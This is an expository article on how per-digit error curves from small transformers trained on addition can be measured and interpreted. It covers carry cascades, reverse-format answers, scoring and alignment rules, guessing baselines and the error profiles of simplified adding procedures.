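# Digit-wise error analysis of neural networks learning addition, and what it can show about their internal algorithms

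## Addition, carries and how a transformer is trained to add

Digit-wise error analysis is a method for studying how a neural network learns arithmetic. A researcher trains a network on addition problems, periodically tests it on sums that were not in its training data, and records how often each digit of the answer is wrong, from the units digit upward. Plotting these error rates over the course of training gives one curve per digit. The curves show which parts of addition the network has learned and when, and several researchers have used them to argue about what procedure the network follows. Most of this work studies small versions of the transformer, the kind of network on which large language models are built. Addition suits this method because researchers can compare the network with agreed answers and a standard way of reaching them.

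### Columns and carries

The schoolbook method adds 347 + 285 one column at a time, starting at the right. In the units column, 7 + 5 makes 12, so 2 goes into the answer and 1 moves to the tens. There, 4 + 8 makes 12 and the extra 1 makes it 13, so 3 goes into the answer and 1 moves to the hundreds. Then 3 + 2 makes 5, the extra 1 makes it 6, and nothing moves on. The answer is 632.

In the sum 347 + 285 = 632, the operands are 347 and 285. A digit place is a position defined by its value (units, tens, hundreds), whatever order the digits are written in. The column sum is the total of the operands' digits at one place before any carry (12, 12 and 5 here, from right to left). A column's carry-in is the amount it receives from the place below (0, 1 and 1), and its carry-out is the amount it passes to the place above (1, 1 and 0). In general, if a column holds the digits a and b and has carry-in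 c, the answer digit is the remainder when a + b + c is divided by 10, and the carry-out is the number of whole tens in a + b + c.

When two numbers are added, each carry is 0 or 1, and the sum of a column's two digits usually determines which. A sum of 8 or less never produces a carry, because a carry-in raises it to at most 9. A sum of 10 or more always produces one. If the sum is 9, the carry-out equals the carry-in.

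Most of the difficulty in what follows comes from columns whose digits sum to 9. In 444 + 555, every column sums to 9, nothing carries, and the answer is 999. In 445 + 555, the units column sums to 10 and carries a 1 into the tens column. This raises the tens column from 9 to 10, so it carries a 1 into the hundreds column, which also rises to 10, and the answer is 1000. Increasing one units digit by one has changed every digit of the answer. This is a carry cascade, in which a carry passes through one or more columns that could not have produced a carry on their own.

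Long cascades are rare in random sums because only ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9. A network can therefore be right nearly all the time and still fail on them. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) reports this pattern in a small transformer trained on five-digit addition. The model handled short cases such as 45 + 55 = 100 well but was unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000.

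Some experiments use more than two operands, which allows larger carries. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) have their networks add four numbers between 0 and 999, so a carry can be anything from 0 to 3. In one of their examples, 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, the units column sums to 20, giving a carry of 2.

### Digits as tokens

A transformer takes in a number as a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list, rather than as a quantity. In most addition experiments, each digit is one token, as are the plus and equals signs, so "347+285=" is eight tokens long. The network converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Components called attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, which allows the network to combine the 7 and the 5, for instance, and further layers process the result at each position. The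 network then assigns every token in the fixed list a probability of coming next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The network therefore produces its answer one digit at a time, and each digit becomes part of the input for the next.

Using one token per digit matters because the tokenizers of ordinary language models often group digits irregularly. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, point out that such a tokenizer might split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2". When they fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on 1,000 addition examples in this default form, it barely learned to add two-digit numbers and scored zero on five-digit ones. Putting spaces between the digits raised accuracy greatly. With ten million examples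 of 30-digit addition, most ways of writing the numbers reached more than 99.9% accuracy, but the default form still had an error of 2.1%. More fundamentally, digit-wise analysis needs separate digits because a token that covers two places does not give a separate prediction for each.

The networks are tiny by current standards. Quirke and Barez used a single-layer transformer. Zhao and colleagues used NanoGPT, an open-source version of GPT, with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes.

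### Training steps, loss and checkpoints

Training begins with random weights. At each step, a program gives the network a batch of solved sums (512 in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues), measures how poor its predictions are, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve them. This measure is called the loss. For one digit, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. Using natural logarithms, a network that spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits has a loss of about 2.3 per digit, and one that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Researchers usually plot the average loss over all the digits and all the sums in a batch.

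A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one moment of training. In one set of experiments, Nogueira and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 2,000. As is usual, they kept only the best one. Digit-wise analysis uses all of them, because each checkpoint supplies one point on every curve.

The test sums have to be new to the network, or a good score might only reflect memorisation. This is easy to arrange with five-digit operands, because there are 10 billion possible problems. Quirke and Barez used 1.8 million of them for training, so low loss is hard to explain by memorisation.

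Researchers then evaluate the test answers in different ways. Nogueira and colleagues use exact-match accuracy, which gives an answer one point if it matches the correct one and zero otherwise. This is the natural measure for anyone who wants a network that can add. It is much less useful for finding out how a network adds, since 633 and 918 both score zero as answers to 347 + 285, even though 633 has one wrong digit and 918 has three.

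### Plain and reverse format

People write numbers from the highest digit down but add them from the lowest digit up. In plain format, the answer is written in the usual order, so a transformer that generates it from left to right has to produce the highest digit first. In reverse format, the training data give the answer from the units digit up, so 128 + 367 is followed by 594 instead of 495. The 5 is called the units digit in both formats.

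*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) makes the best-known case for reversing, based on two short lemmas. The first is that, to always be right, a procedure that writes the highest digit first must read every digit of both operands before it writes anything. Suppose one operand is 999 and the other is all zeros except for one digit that the procedure has not read. If that digit is 0, the answer is 0999, with a leading 0. If it is 1, the answer is 1000, 1009 or 1099, depending on its place, and the leading digit is 1. No procedure can distinguish these cases without reading the digit. The second lemma is that a procedure that starts from the units needs only the two operand digits and the carry-in at each place.

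In reverse format the carry does not appear in the text, but the network can work it out from the column just below. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that fill in blanks in a text and need not go from left to right, explains the one case that looks hard. If the operand digits below add up to 9, an answer digit of 0 there means that a carry came through, and a 9 means that none did. At each step of the cascade in 445 + 555, the network therefore only has to look one place down. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) points out that in plain format, by contrast, carries run against the direction in which the network generates the text.

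Lee and colleagues tested the idea on three-digit addition with the same size of NanoGPT described above. According to the preprint, *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), accuracy in plain format levelled off slightly above 85% even with 10,000 training examples. In reverse format, the network went from being unable to add to adding perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. The published version reports average accuracies of 92.65% for plain and 99.87% for reverse. The gap widened with longer numbers. It also appeared in GPT-3 Davinci, a much larger model, which scored 34% in plain format and 80.9% in reverse after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

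Part of the gap between plain and reverse format in the small networks comes from a difference in how the examples were marked. Lee and colleagues put a dollar sign at each end of every reverse-format example but not the plain ones. When they added the same signs to the plain examples in an appendix, accuracy at 10,000 examples rose from 88.17% to 97.76%. Reverse format still reached higher accuracy with fewer examples, but the missing signs seem to account for most of plain format's shortfall at that training set size.

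Other results also suggest that the advantage may not hold in general. In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues compared the two orders on numbers of up to 60 digits, with far more training, and found a negligible difference, with accuracy in addition of at least 99.8% either way. Zhao and colleagues, using four operands and a million training examples, found that the plain-format network converged faster. These results do not strictly contradict those of Lee and colleagues, who measured how many different examples a network needs, whereas Zhao and colleagues tracked how its errors fell over training steps. Reversal has still become common practice. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), which cites the 2023 preprint among its precedents, reverses the operands as well as the answer.

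The first lemma applies only to procedures that are never wrong, so it gives no reason to expect the leading digit of the answer to be the last one learned. A network can get that digit right most of the time without fully handling carries. In a random three-digit sum, the hundreds digits alone determine it nine times out of ten, and the units digits affect it only when the hundreds and tens columns both sum to 9, which happens once in a hundred.

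### The first per-digit curves

Quirke and Barez trace the idea of a separate curve for each digit to work that Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum put online in 2022. That work was mainly about grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to get new ones right. Five-digit addition was a side experiment, and the published account is in an appendix to Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

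The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on fresh random sums at every step, so problems almost never repeated. The average loss fell in a series of small bumps. The sum of two five-digit numbers has six digits, counting a possible leading 0, and splitting the loss by digit explained the bumps, because each digit's loss had its own sudden drop. The loss on the first digit the network writes began to fall at around step 150, and the loss on the second at around step 270. The second drop isn't visible in the average because it overlaps with the end of the first.

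Quirke (2023), in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, a report from a weekend research event, quotes two more observations from the 2022 work. Fifteen-digit addition gave sixteen separate drops, and their order changed from one training run to the next, although "token 0" and "token 1" tended to come first. Quirke attributed the early success of token 0 to its being the units digit, which is the easiest because it never has a carry-in. This reasoning is sound for the units digit, but token 0 is the leading digit. In their later paper, Quirke and Barez label the digits correctly and give a different reason, that the leading digit can only be 0 or 1.

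This is a small mistake in an exploratory report, but it shows how easy it is to fit an explanation to a per-digit curve. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) again plots these curves for five-digit addition, and published studies still disagree about which digits models learn first.

### What the curves might reveal

Quirke and Barez note that the 2022 work showed the separate drops without identifying the circuits behind them, meaning the parts of the network that do each piece of the calculation. The curves are black-box evidence because they are based only on the sums that go in and the answers, or probabilities, that come out. White-box evidence also draws on the network's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular sum. For example, a researcher with white-box access can overwrite the output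 of one attention head and see which digits go wrong.

Black-box evidence, which uses only a network's outputs, is easier to collect, and the same test works on a network of any design. But different procedures can give identical answers. One procedure might add from the units up and pass each carry along. For each column, another might find the nearest column to the right whose digits do not sum to 9, and use that column alone to determine whether a carry is coming. Both are correct on every sum, so a network that has finished learning would give the same answers whichever it used. A half-trained network makes mistakes, however, and those mistakes might depend on which procedure it is learning. Can a digit-by-digit record of them show which algorithm the network runs?

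## Measuring the error at each digit place

A researcher has to decide which digits of each wrong answer are wrong before using a half-trained network's mistakes as evidence. This takes care because a network often writes answers that are too long or too short early in training, and in reverse format it writes them backwards. Zhao and colleagues give an exact rule in an appendix.

### From a raw answer to an error rate

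Let W be the number of digits in the longest correct answer in the test set. Four operands between 0 and 999 add up to at most 3996, so there W is 4. The rule has four steps for each test sum:

1. Remove any end marker from the network's output and, in reverse format, turn the digits round so that the highest comes first.
2. If the result has more than W digits, keep only the rightmost W.
3. If it has fewer, add zeros on the left until it has W. Pad the correct answer in the same way.
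4. Compare the two strings place by place.

The digit-wise error at place i after t training steps is the share of the N test sums in which the two digits at that place differ:

Eᵢ(t) = (1/N) Σₖ 1[dᵢ(aₖ) ≠ dᵢ(pₖ)]

aₖ is the kth correct answer after padding, pₖ is the network's answer to the same sum after steps 1 to 3, and dᵢ gives the digit at place i, with the units at place 0. The bracket 1[...] equals 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match.

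The table applies the rule to five invented answers from a network that writes in reverse format.

| Correct answer | Raw output | After steps 1 to 3 | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1740 | 0471 | 1740 | right | right | right | right |
| 0456 | 664 | 0466 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2183 | 38125 | 2183 | right | right | right | right |
| 2047 | 74 | 0047 | wrong | right | right | right |
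| 0999 | 0001 | 1000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Digit-wise error** | | | **40%** | **20%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The order of the steps matters for the raw output 38125. If a program cut the output to four digits before reversing it, it would keep 8125 and lose the 3, which is the units digit. It would then reverse 8125 to 5218 and mark all four digits wrong. This scoring mistake would raise the error at every place by 20 percentage points.

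Aligning answers from the left can also mark correct digits as wrong. If the network answers 47 when the correct sum is 2047, left alignment compares the 4 with the 2 and the 7 with the 0, so both digits count as errors even though the network put them in the right places. Left alignment also mixes digit places in the averages, since 1740 begins with a thousands digit and 456 with a hundreds digit. With two operands between 0 and 999, about half of all sums have three digits or fewer, so a curve for "the first digit" would combine results from different places. Some researchers avoid the problem by giving every answer in the training data the same number of digits. Quirke and Barez, for example, write the answer to 11111 + 22222 as 033333.

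The rule is lenient in two ways. The network's full third answer was 52183, which is wrong by 50,000, but it has no errors at any place because step 2 discards the extra digit. The answer 47 is counted as having a 0 in the hundreds, though the network didn't write one. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of number skills for language models, also aligns whole numbers from the units digit, but it counts a missing digit as an error and separately reports how far the answer's length is off. By that rule, the hundreds error in the table would be 40%. The difference probably matters most at early checkpoints, since in the benchmark's tests of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on integer addition, the lengths stayed close to correct even where accuracy on individual digits fell sharply.

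### What guessing would score

An error rate is hard to interpret unless we know what rate a network could get while ignoring the operands. If the operands' units digits are random, the answer's units digit is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, so a network that always writes the same digit there is wrong 90% of the time. The same is true of the tens and hundreds digits when each operand is drawn evenly from 0 to 999.

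The possible values of the thousands digit are not equally likely. Dividing each of four operands by 1,000 gives roughly uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the thousands digit is 0 when they add up to less than 1. The probability that such numbers add up to less than 1 is 1/2 for two numbers (the area of a triangle in a unit square), 1/6 for three (the volume of a pyramid in a unit cube) and 1/24 for four. By symmetry, the probability that four add up to more than 3 is also 1/24. The remaining 22/24 divides evenly between totals from 1 to 2 and totals from 2 to 3, so the thousands digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of about 1/24, 11/24, 11/24 and 1/24. A network that always writes 1 is therefore wrong about 54% of the time (13/24).

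An untrained network guesses among all its symbols, so it is wrong at least 90% of the time at every digit place. Once it learns that sums tend to start with 1 or 2, its error at the thousands place can drop to 54% while the error at the other three places stays at 90%. The network can make this improvement without using the operands, although on a chart it looks like the first step in learning to add.

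Small transformers go through such a stage. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained one- and two-layer transformers on simple numerical tasks and found that they tended to repeat the same symbol early in training. In the main task, which asked for sums of neighbouring numbers in a list, the share of output symbols that matched the next one rose to about 80% within about 50 training steps. A network that answered every four-operand sum with 1111 would be wrong 54% of the time in the thousands place and 90% of the time in each of the other places.

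Guessing gives a different error rate at each digit place, so each place's curve needs its own reference line. An error of 27% in the thousands is half the guessing rate of 54%, while in the units, half the guessing rate of 90% is 45%. With two operands, the top digit can only be 0 or 1, and its reference line is at about 50%.

### Supplied digits or the network's own

In reverse format, a network writes the units digit first, so that digit is already part of its input when it writes the tens digit. A researcher can let the network continue from its own digits (free generation) or replace them with the correct ones (teacher forcing). Ordinary training uses teacher forcing. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) describes a common worry that a network trained only on correct text never learns to continue from its own mistakes, so early mistakes compound.

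The two methods can give quite different curves. Suppose a network adding 445 + 555 = 1000 writes the units digit correctly but misses the carry into the tens and writes 9 there. In a column that sums to 9, an answer digit of 9 normally means that no carry came in, so a network that relies on this clue will write another 9 in the hundreds and stop. Its answer, 990, has three wrong digits. Under teacher forcing, the researcher replaces the 9 in the tens with the correct 0 before the network continues. The network then gets the hundreds and thousands right, so only the tens digit counts as an error. Teacher forcing comes closer to measuring whether the network can do the step at each place, while free generation measures the answers it would give on its own.

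Zhao and colleagues measure digit-wise errors under free generation, while Nanda and colleagues compute per-digit losses with teacher forcing. Two charts of the same network might differ for this reason alone.

In plain format, teacher forcing also gives the network information about the lower digits, because it supplies the correct higher ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives the example of adding two random single-digit numbers, where the units digit of the answer is more likely to be small if the tens digit is 1. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 have a sum of 10 or more, and the most common units digit among those sums is 0, with nine pairs. Among the other 55 pairs, the most common is 9, with ten pairs. A network that ignores both operands and writes 0 after a tens digit of 1 and 9 after a tens digit of 0 is therefore right for 19 pairs in 100, an error of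 81% instead of the 90% expected from random guessing. In longer sums, the network can get the same information by comparing the tens digit of the answer with those of the operands, which shows whether there was a carry from the units.

The same paper tests whether such clues affect training. In one version of three-digit addition, dummy symbols replaced the answer digits in the network's input, so it had to predict each digit without seeing the others. This network learned more efficiently than an ordinary plain-format network, though slightly less efficiently than a reverse-format one. This suggests that the supplied digits encouraged a shortcut, although the paper does not identify exactly which one.

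### Loss, decoding and sample size

Some researchers plot the loss at each place instead of the error rate. Loss can change even when the error rate does not. For example, if the probability a network gives to the correct digit rises from 10% to 40% while another digit stays at 45%, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.9, but the network's most probable digit is still wrong. Plots of loss also need their own reference lines. A network that has learned only how common each digit is would have a loss of 2.3 at the lower places and 0.98 at the thousands place of a four-operand sum.

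Networks that behave very differently can have the same average loss. Quirke and Barez report a final training loss of 0.009 for five-digit addition. A network would reach that figure by giving every correct digit a probability of 99.1%. Another would reach it by being almost certain and correct on 999 digits in 1,000 and giving the correct digit a probability of about one in 8,000 in the remaining case. If both networks always write their most probable digit, only the second makes errors, and those rare errors may occur in the long carry cascades that a researcher wants to find.

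A network's answer can be read by always taking the most probable digit, which is called greedy decoding, or by sampling, which picks each digit at random according to its probability. Zhao and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and this setting raises each probability to the power of 1.25 and rescales the results to add up to one. If the correct digit has a probability of 90% and a single rival has the other 10%, greedy decoding is always right, but sampling at this temperature is wrong about 6% of the time. Sampled error rates therefore include some of the network's uncertainty as well as cases where its most probable digit is wrong. Sampling also slightly changes the guessing baseline. A network that had learned only the frequencies of the thousands digit would be wrong 56% of the time at this temperature. Zhao and colleagues repeat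 their addition experiments with greedy decoding and find the same learning order.

The size of the test set limits how small a difference the curves can show. Yang and colleagues use 1,000 test sums for each task and length, so an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point. With 10,000 sums, it would be 0.3 points. Even if a network makes no errors on 1,000 sums, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Estimates are least precise for rare cases. Among 1,000 random three-digit sums with two operands, only about ten have hundreds and tens columns that both sum to 9.

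The test sums also have to resemble the training sums, unless the aim is to measure how well the network handles unfamiliar ones. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), each network trains on sums in which at least one operand has a given number of digits, but the tests also include shorter numbers. Error is highest at the top digit place of the training operands and the place above it. The paper attributes this to the training data, which never has zeros from both operands in that top place. High error at these two places therefore reflects a gap in the training data and is weak evidence of how hard the places are in themselves.

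The spacing between checkpoints determines whether a learning order is visible. In the five-digit experiment of Nanda and colleagues, the losses on the first two digits started to fall only about 120 steps apart, very early in training. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, both drops would have begun before the first measurement. When checkpoints are frequent, however, results fluctuate from one to the next. Zhao and colleagues smoothed out these fluctuations in their study of the size of the network's errors by pooling several neighbouring checkpoints, using intervals of 200 steps early in training and 2,000 later on.

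Finally, the random seed sets the network's starting weights and often the order of its training examples, so a researcher needs several runs to know whether a pattern is typical. Zhao and colleagues repeated their reverse-format experiment with two more seeds and found the same order with slightly different timing. This suggests the order is typical, but two extra runs could easily miss a less common outcome. A separate group, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained addition networks from hundreds of seeds on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. At many network sizes, the results fell into two clusters, networks that did well on the longer numbers and networks that did not, so an average over all the runs describes neither cluster. Averaging also distorts learning curves. If the units error drops suddenly at step 10,000 in one run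 and at step 30,000 in another, the average has two half-sized drops that occurred in neither run.

### From single digits to whole answers

If errors at different places were independent, exact-match accuracy would be the product of the accuracies at each place. Suppose a network is right 99% of the time in the thousands, 95% in the hundreds, 80% in the tens and 60% in the units. Then

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 0.45,

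so about 45% of its answers would be completely right. Without independence, these four figures only place exact-match accuracy somewhere between 34% and 60%. It can't be higher than the accuracy at the worst place, and it is lowest when no answer contains more than one wrong digit.

In addition the errors are often not independent, because one mistaken carry can spoil several digits. The table of invented answers shows the effect on a small scale. The accuracies there are 60%, 80%, 60% and 80%, with a product of 23%, yet two of the five answers match completely after padding and cutting, because four of the six wrong digits are in a single answer. (Only one of the five matches before cutting, so it matters which version a researcher reports.)

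In free generation, earlier errors may also make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked language models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at a fixed later turn, although models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect. The experiment tested errors across turns of a conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about errors across the digits of one answer.

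*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that seemed to be absent in smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that strict scoring could create this impression. Suppose the probability p of getting one digit right rises smoothly with model size. By the product rule, exact-match accuracy on an answer of L digits is roughly p to the power L, whereas the expected number of wrong digits is L × (1 − p). With five digits, as p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, exact-match accuracy rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, and the expected number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. A model can therefore improve considerably on single digits while its exact-match score stays close to zero.

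Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the digits are not independent and treat the formula as an approximation. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of single-token changes needed to correct an answer), performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance, so the apparent zero accuracy came partly from small test sets.

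The objection drew several replies, though the 2022 paper had already considered it in an appendix, where three language tasks showed sudden improvement even under measures that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions whether edit distance is a sensible measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 is one edit away from correct but 7,000 too low. Digit-wise error has the same weakness, but it does record that the wrong digit is in the thousands place.

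*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth score can improve without any relevant learning. Its example is the Brier score, the squared error of a model's probabilities, where lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option scores 1.5 on average, and one that spreads it evenly scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The fall in the error at the thousands place from 90% to 54% is the same kind of improvement.

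*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* evaluates addition with a continuous counterpart of exact match, the teacher-forced loss on the worst digit of each answer. The networks still fell into two clusters, so strict scoring cannot fully explain the clusters in that experiment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

That debate is mostly about models of different sizes, but the product rule also applies to one network at successive checkpoints. Its exact-match accuracy may stay near zero while several digit-wise errors are falling, then climb quickly when the last one falls. Scoring digits separately removes this distortion, but the curves may still not be smooth. Nanda and colleagues found a sharp drop in the loss on each digit, and Gopalani and Hu found long plateaus followed by sudden drops in the loss. In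 Gopalani and Hu's main task, the network's attention was already shifting towards the relevant inputs during the plateau, while the loss barely moved. A network can therefore be changing internally in ways that will later let it get a digit right, even while the curve for that digit is flat.

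## What simple ways of adding would score at each place

Guessing baselines show what a network can score without using the operands. Most checkpoints score between guessing and perfect addition. To interpret them, a researcher needs to know what incomplete ways of adding would score, which can be worked out on paper before training a network. The calculations below use two operands, each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so every operand digit is uniform and the answer has four places.

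### How often each column carries

Moj (2026), in *Cascade-free sequences, dispersion index, and state avoidance for stateful digit-wise operations*, divides pairs of digits into those that generate a carry, those that propagate one and those that kill it. Of the 100 pairs in base 10, 45 generate a carry, 10 propagate one (the pairs that sum to 9) and 45 kill it. The units column has no carry-in, so it carries with a probability of 0.45. Each higher column can also propagate a carry from below. If cᵢ is the probability of a carry into place i, with the units at place 0 and c₀ = 0, then

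cᵢ₊₁ = 0.45 + 0.1 × cᵢ

This gives a probability of 0.45 for a carry into the tens, 0.495 for the hundreds and 0.4995 for the thousands. These numbers can be checked by counting. For example, a carry enters the hundreds exactly when the last two digits of the operands, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 100 or more, and 4,950 of the 10,000 possible pairs do.

Holte (1997), in *Carries, Combinatorics, and an Amazing Matrix*, treats the general case. With random digits, the carries form a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of each carry depends only on the previous carry. When two numbers are added, half of the columns carry in the long run, whatever the base. In Holte's example of two random fifty-digit numbers, 23 of the 50 columns carried.

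These probabilities apply only if the operands' digits are uniformly distributed. If the operands run from 100 to 999, a carry reaches the thousands in 60% of sums, because neither hundreds digit can be 0. A researcher who uses such a test set has to recalculate all the figures that follow.

### Adding columns without carrying

A procedure that adds each column correctly but never carries would answer 445 + 555 with 0990. It gets a digit wrong whenever a carry should have come in, so its error rate at each place is the probability of a carry into that place: 0% at the units, 45% at the tens, 49.5% at the hundreds and 49.95% at the thousands. It does no better than guessing at the thousands, where it always writes 0. Its exact-match accuracy is 17% (0.55³), because an answer is right only if none of the three columns carries.

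Disabling part of a trained network can make it leave out most carries while it still adds the columns. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers perfectly and then disabled the last feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. In sums without carries, the damaged networks still got 90% to 96% of the digits right at each place. Where a carry was due, at most 14% of the digits were right, but adding 1 to each digit made at least 86% of them right.

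With four operands, adding each column without carrying does worse than guessing. According to Holte's formula, the carry into the tens is 0 in only 7% of sums, 1 in 53%, 2 in 38% and 3 in 2%. Ignoring it makes the tens digit wrong 93% of the time and the hundreds digit wrong 96% of the time, compared with 90% for a guess. In the four-operand task of Zhao and colleagues, a network could therefore add every column correctly without carrying and still seem to have learned only the units. If it always added 1 to the tens column, regardless of the units digits, its error there would fall to 47%.

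### Looking one column to the right

A better procedure works out each carry from the column immediately to the right, assuming that column receives no carry itself. This always gives the correct tens digit, because the units column never receives a carry. The hundreds digit is wrong when the tens digits sum to 9 and the units column carries, which happens in 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5% of sums. The thousands digit is likewise wrong in 0.1 × 0.495 = 4.95% of sums, and the error rate approaches 5% for digits further left.

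Computer engineers build adders like this on purpose, because waiting for a long carry takes time and long carries are rare. *An Accurate and Efficient Method to Calculate the Error Statistics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes several, including the Almost Correct Adder, which works out each carry from only a fixed number of lower bits. *Design and Analysis of High Performance Heterogeneous Block-based Approximate Adders* (2021) calculates the error from a cut-off carry as the same kind of product, the probability that a lower segment generates a carry times the probability that the next segment passes it on. Each extra column in the window only halves the error in binary, because a column passes a carry on half the time, but reduces it tenfold in decimal. A decimal procedure that looked two columns to the right would get the hundreds digit right every time and the thousands digit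 wrong in 0.45% of sums.

The errors are small at each place but add up over a whole answer. One-column lookahead gives a completely correct answer only when no column that sums to 9 receives a carry. Moj counts the sums with this property. If a(L) is the number of such sums with L-digit operands, then in base 10

a(L) = 100 × a(L − 1) − 450 × a(L − 2)

with a(0) = 1 and a(1) = 100. The 450 is the number of ways to have a pair that generates a carry (45) just below a pair that propagates it (10). Dividing by the number of possible sums gives an exact-match accuracy of 91% for three-digit operands, 83% for five-digit ones and about 40% for twenty-digit ones, although the error at any single place never exceeds 5%.

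*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann) provides the closest published baseline for language models, and argues that several of them look only one column ahead. It calculates that a procedure that does this, and chooses at random whether to carry when the column to the right sums to 9, would get the first digit of a two-operand answer right 97.4% of the time. This figure treats the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. But ten digit pairs sum to 9 and only one sums to 0, so with uniform digits the procedure has to guess in 10% of cases and is right 95% of the time. For four operands, nine of the 37 possible column sums leave the carry uncertain. These come up in 30% of cases, so the accuracy is 85% instead of the published 87.8%. A model that scored 96% on two operands would therefore fall short of the published figure but beat the corrected one.

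The error profile also depends on how the procedure handles a column sum of 9. If it guesses at random, the error is 5% at the tens, hundreds and thousands alike. If it always assumes that a carry comes in, the error is 10% at the tens, 5.5% at the hundreds and 5.05% at the thousands. Both versions differ little from the original at the hundreds, where the original's error is 4.5%, but clearly at the tens, where the original's error is 0%.

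### Estimating the whole sum

A third procedure works with the whole total instead of column by column. It takes the true total, adds a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, rounds to a whole number and writes down the digits. For 347 + 285, which is 632, it might write 629 or 636.

The estimate is off by about 4 on average. The hundreds digit is wrong when the estimate and the true total fall on different sides of a multiple of 100. These multiples are 100 apart, so an error of 4 crosses one about 4% of the time. Multiples of 10 are much closer together, so the tens digit is wrong more often, in 39% of sums. The units digit is right only if the error is 0 or a multiple of 10, so it is wrong about 90% of the time, the same as with random guessing.

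The error rate at each place depends on how large the typical error is compared with the place value. Making the standard deviation ten times smaller gives each place the error rate that the next higher place had before, apart from small differences due to rounding at the units. The table shows this for three standard deviations, alongside the procedures that work with columns.

| Procedure | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
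|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 999 | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Adding columns without carrying | 49.95% | 49.5% | 45% | 0% |
| Looking one column to the right | 4.95% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Looking two columns to the right | 0.45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Estimating, standard deviation 50 | 4% | 39% | 90% | 90% |
| Estimating, standard deviation 5 | 0.4% | 4% | 39% | 90% |
| Estimating, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 32% |

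### The learning orders these procedures would produce

A network could start with a rough estimate of the sum and make it steadily more precise during training. Zhao and colleagues report errors that narrow in roughly this way. The error rate at the hundreds digit falls to 45%, half the rate for guessing, when the standard deviation of the estimate's error reaches about 60. The same happens at the tens when it reaches about 6, and at the units at about 0.7. If the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor every thousand steps, the error curves for these places fall one after another at nearly even intervals, starting with the hundreds. Such a network improves at a single skill and never handles any digit separately, but a researcher who saw these curves might conclude that it had learned the hundreds, then the tens, then the units, as separate skills.

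A network that learns to add columns and then learns to carry improves in the opposite order, with lower places ahead. Suppose it works out each carry from only the next column to the right in a growing share q of sums, and ignores carries in the rest. Its error rates are then 0% at the units, (45 − 45q)% at the tens, (49.5 − 45q)% at the hundreds and (49.95 − 45q)% at the thousands. When q is one half, these are 0%, 22.5%, 27% and 27.45%. With 1,000 test sums, each of the last three has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The chart would clearly show the error at the units falling first, might show the tens ahead of the hundreds, and couldn't separate the hundreds from the thousands.

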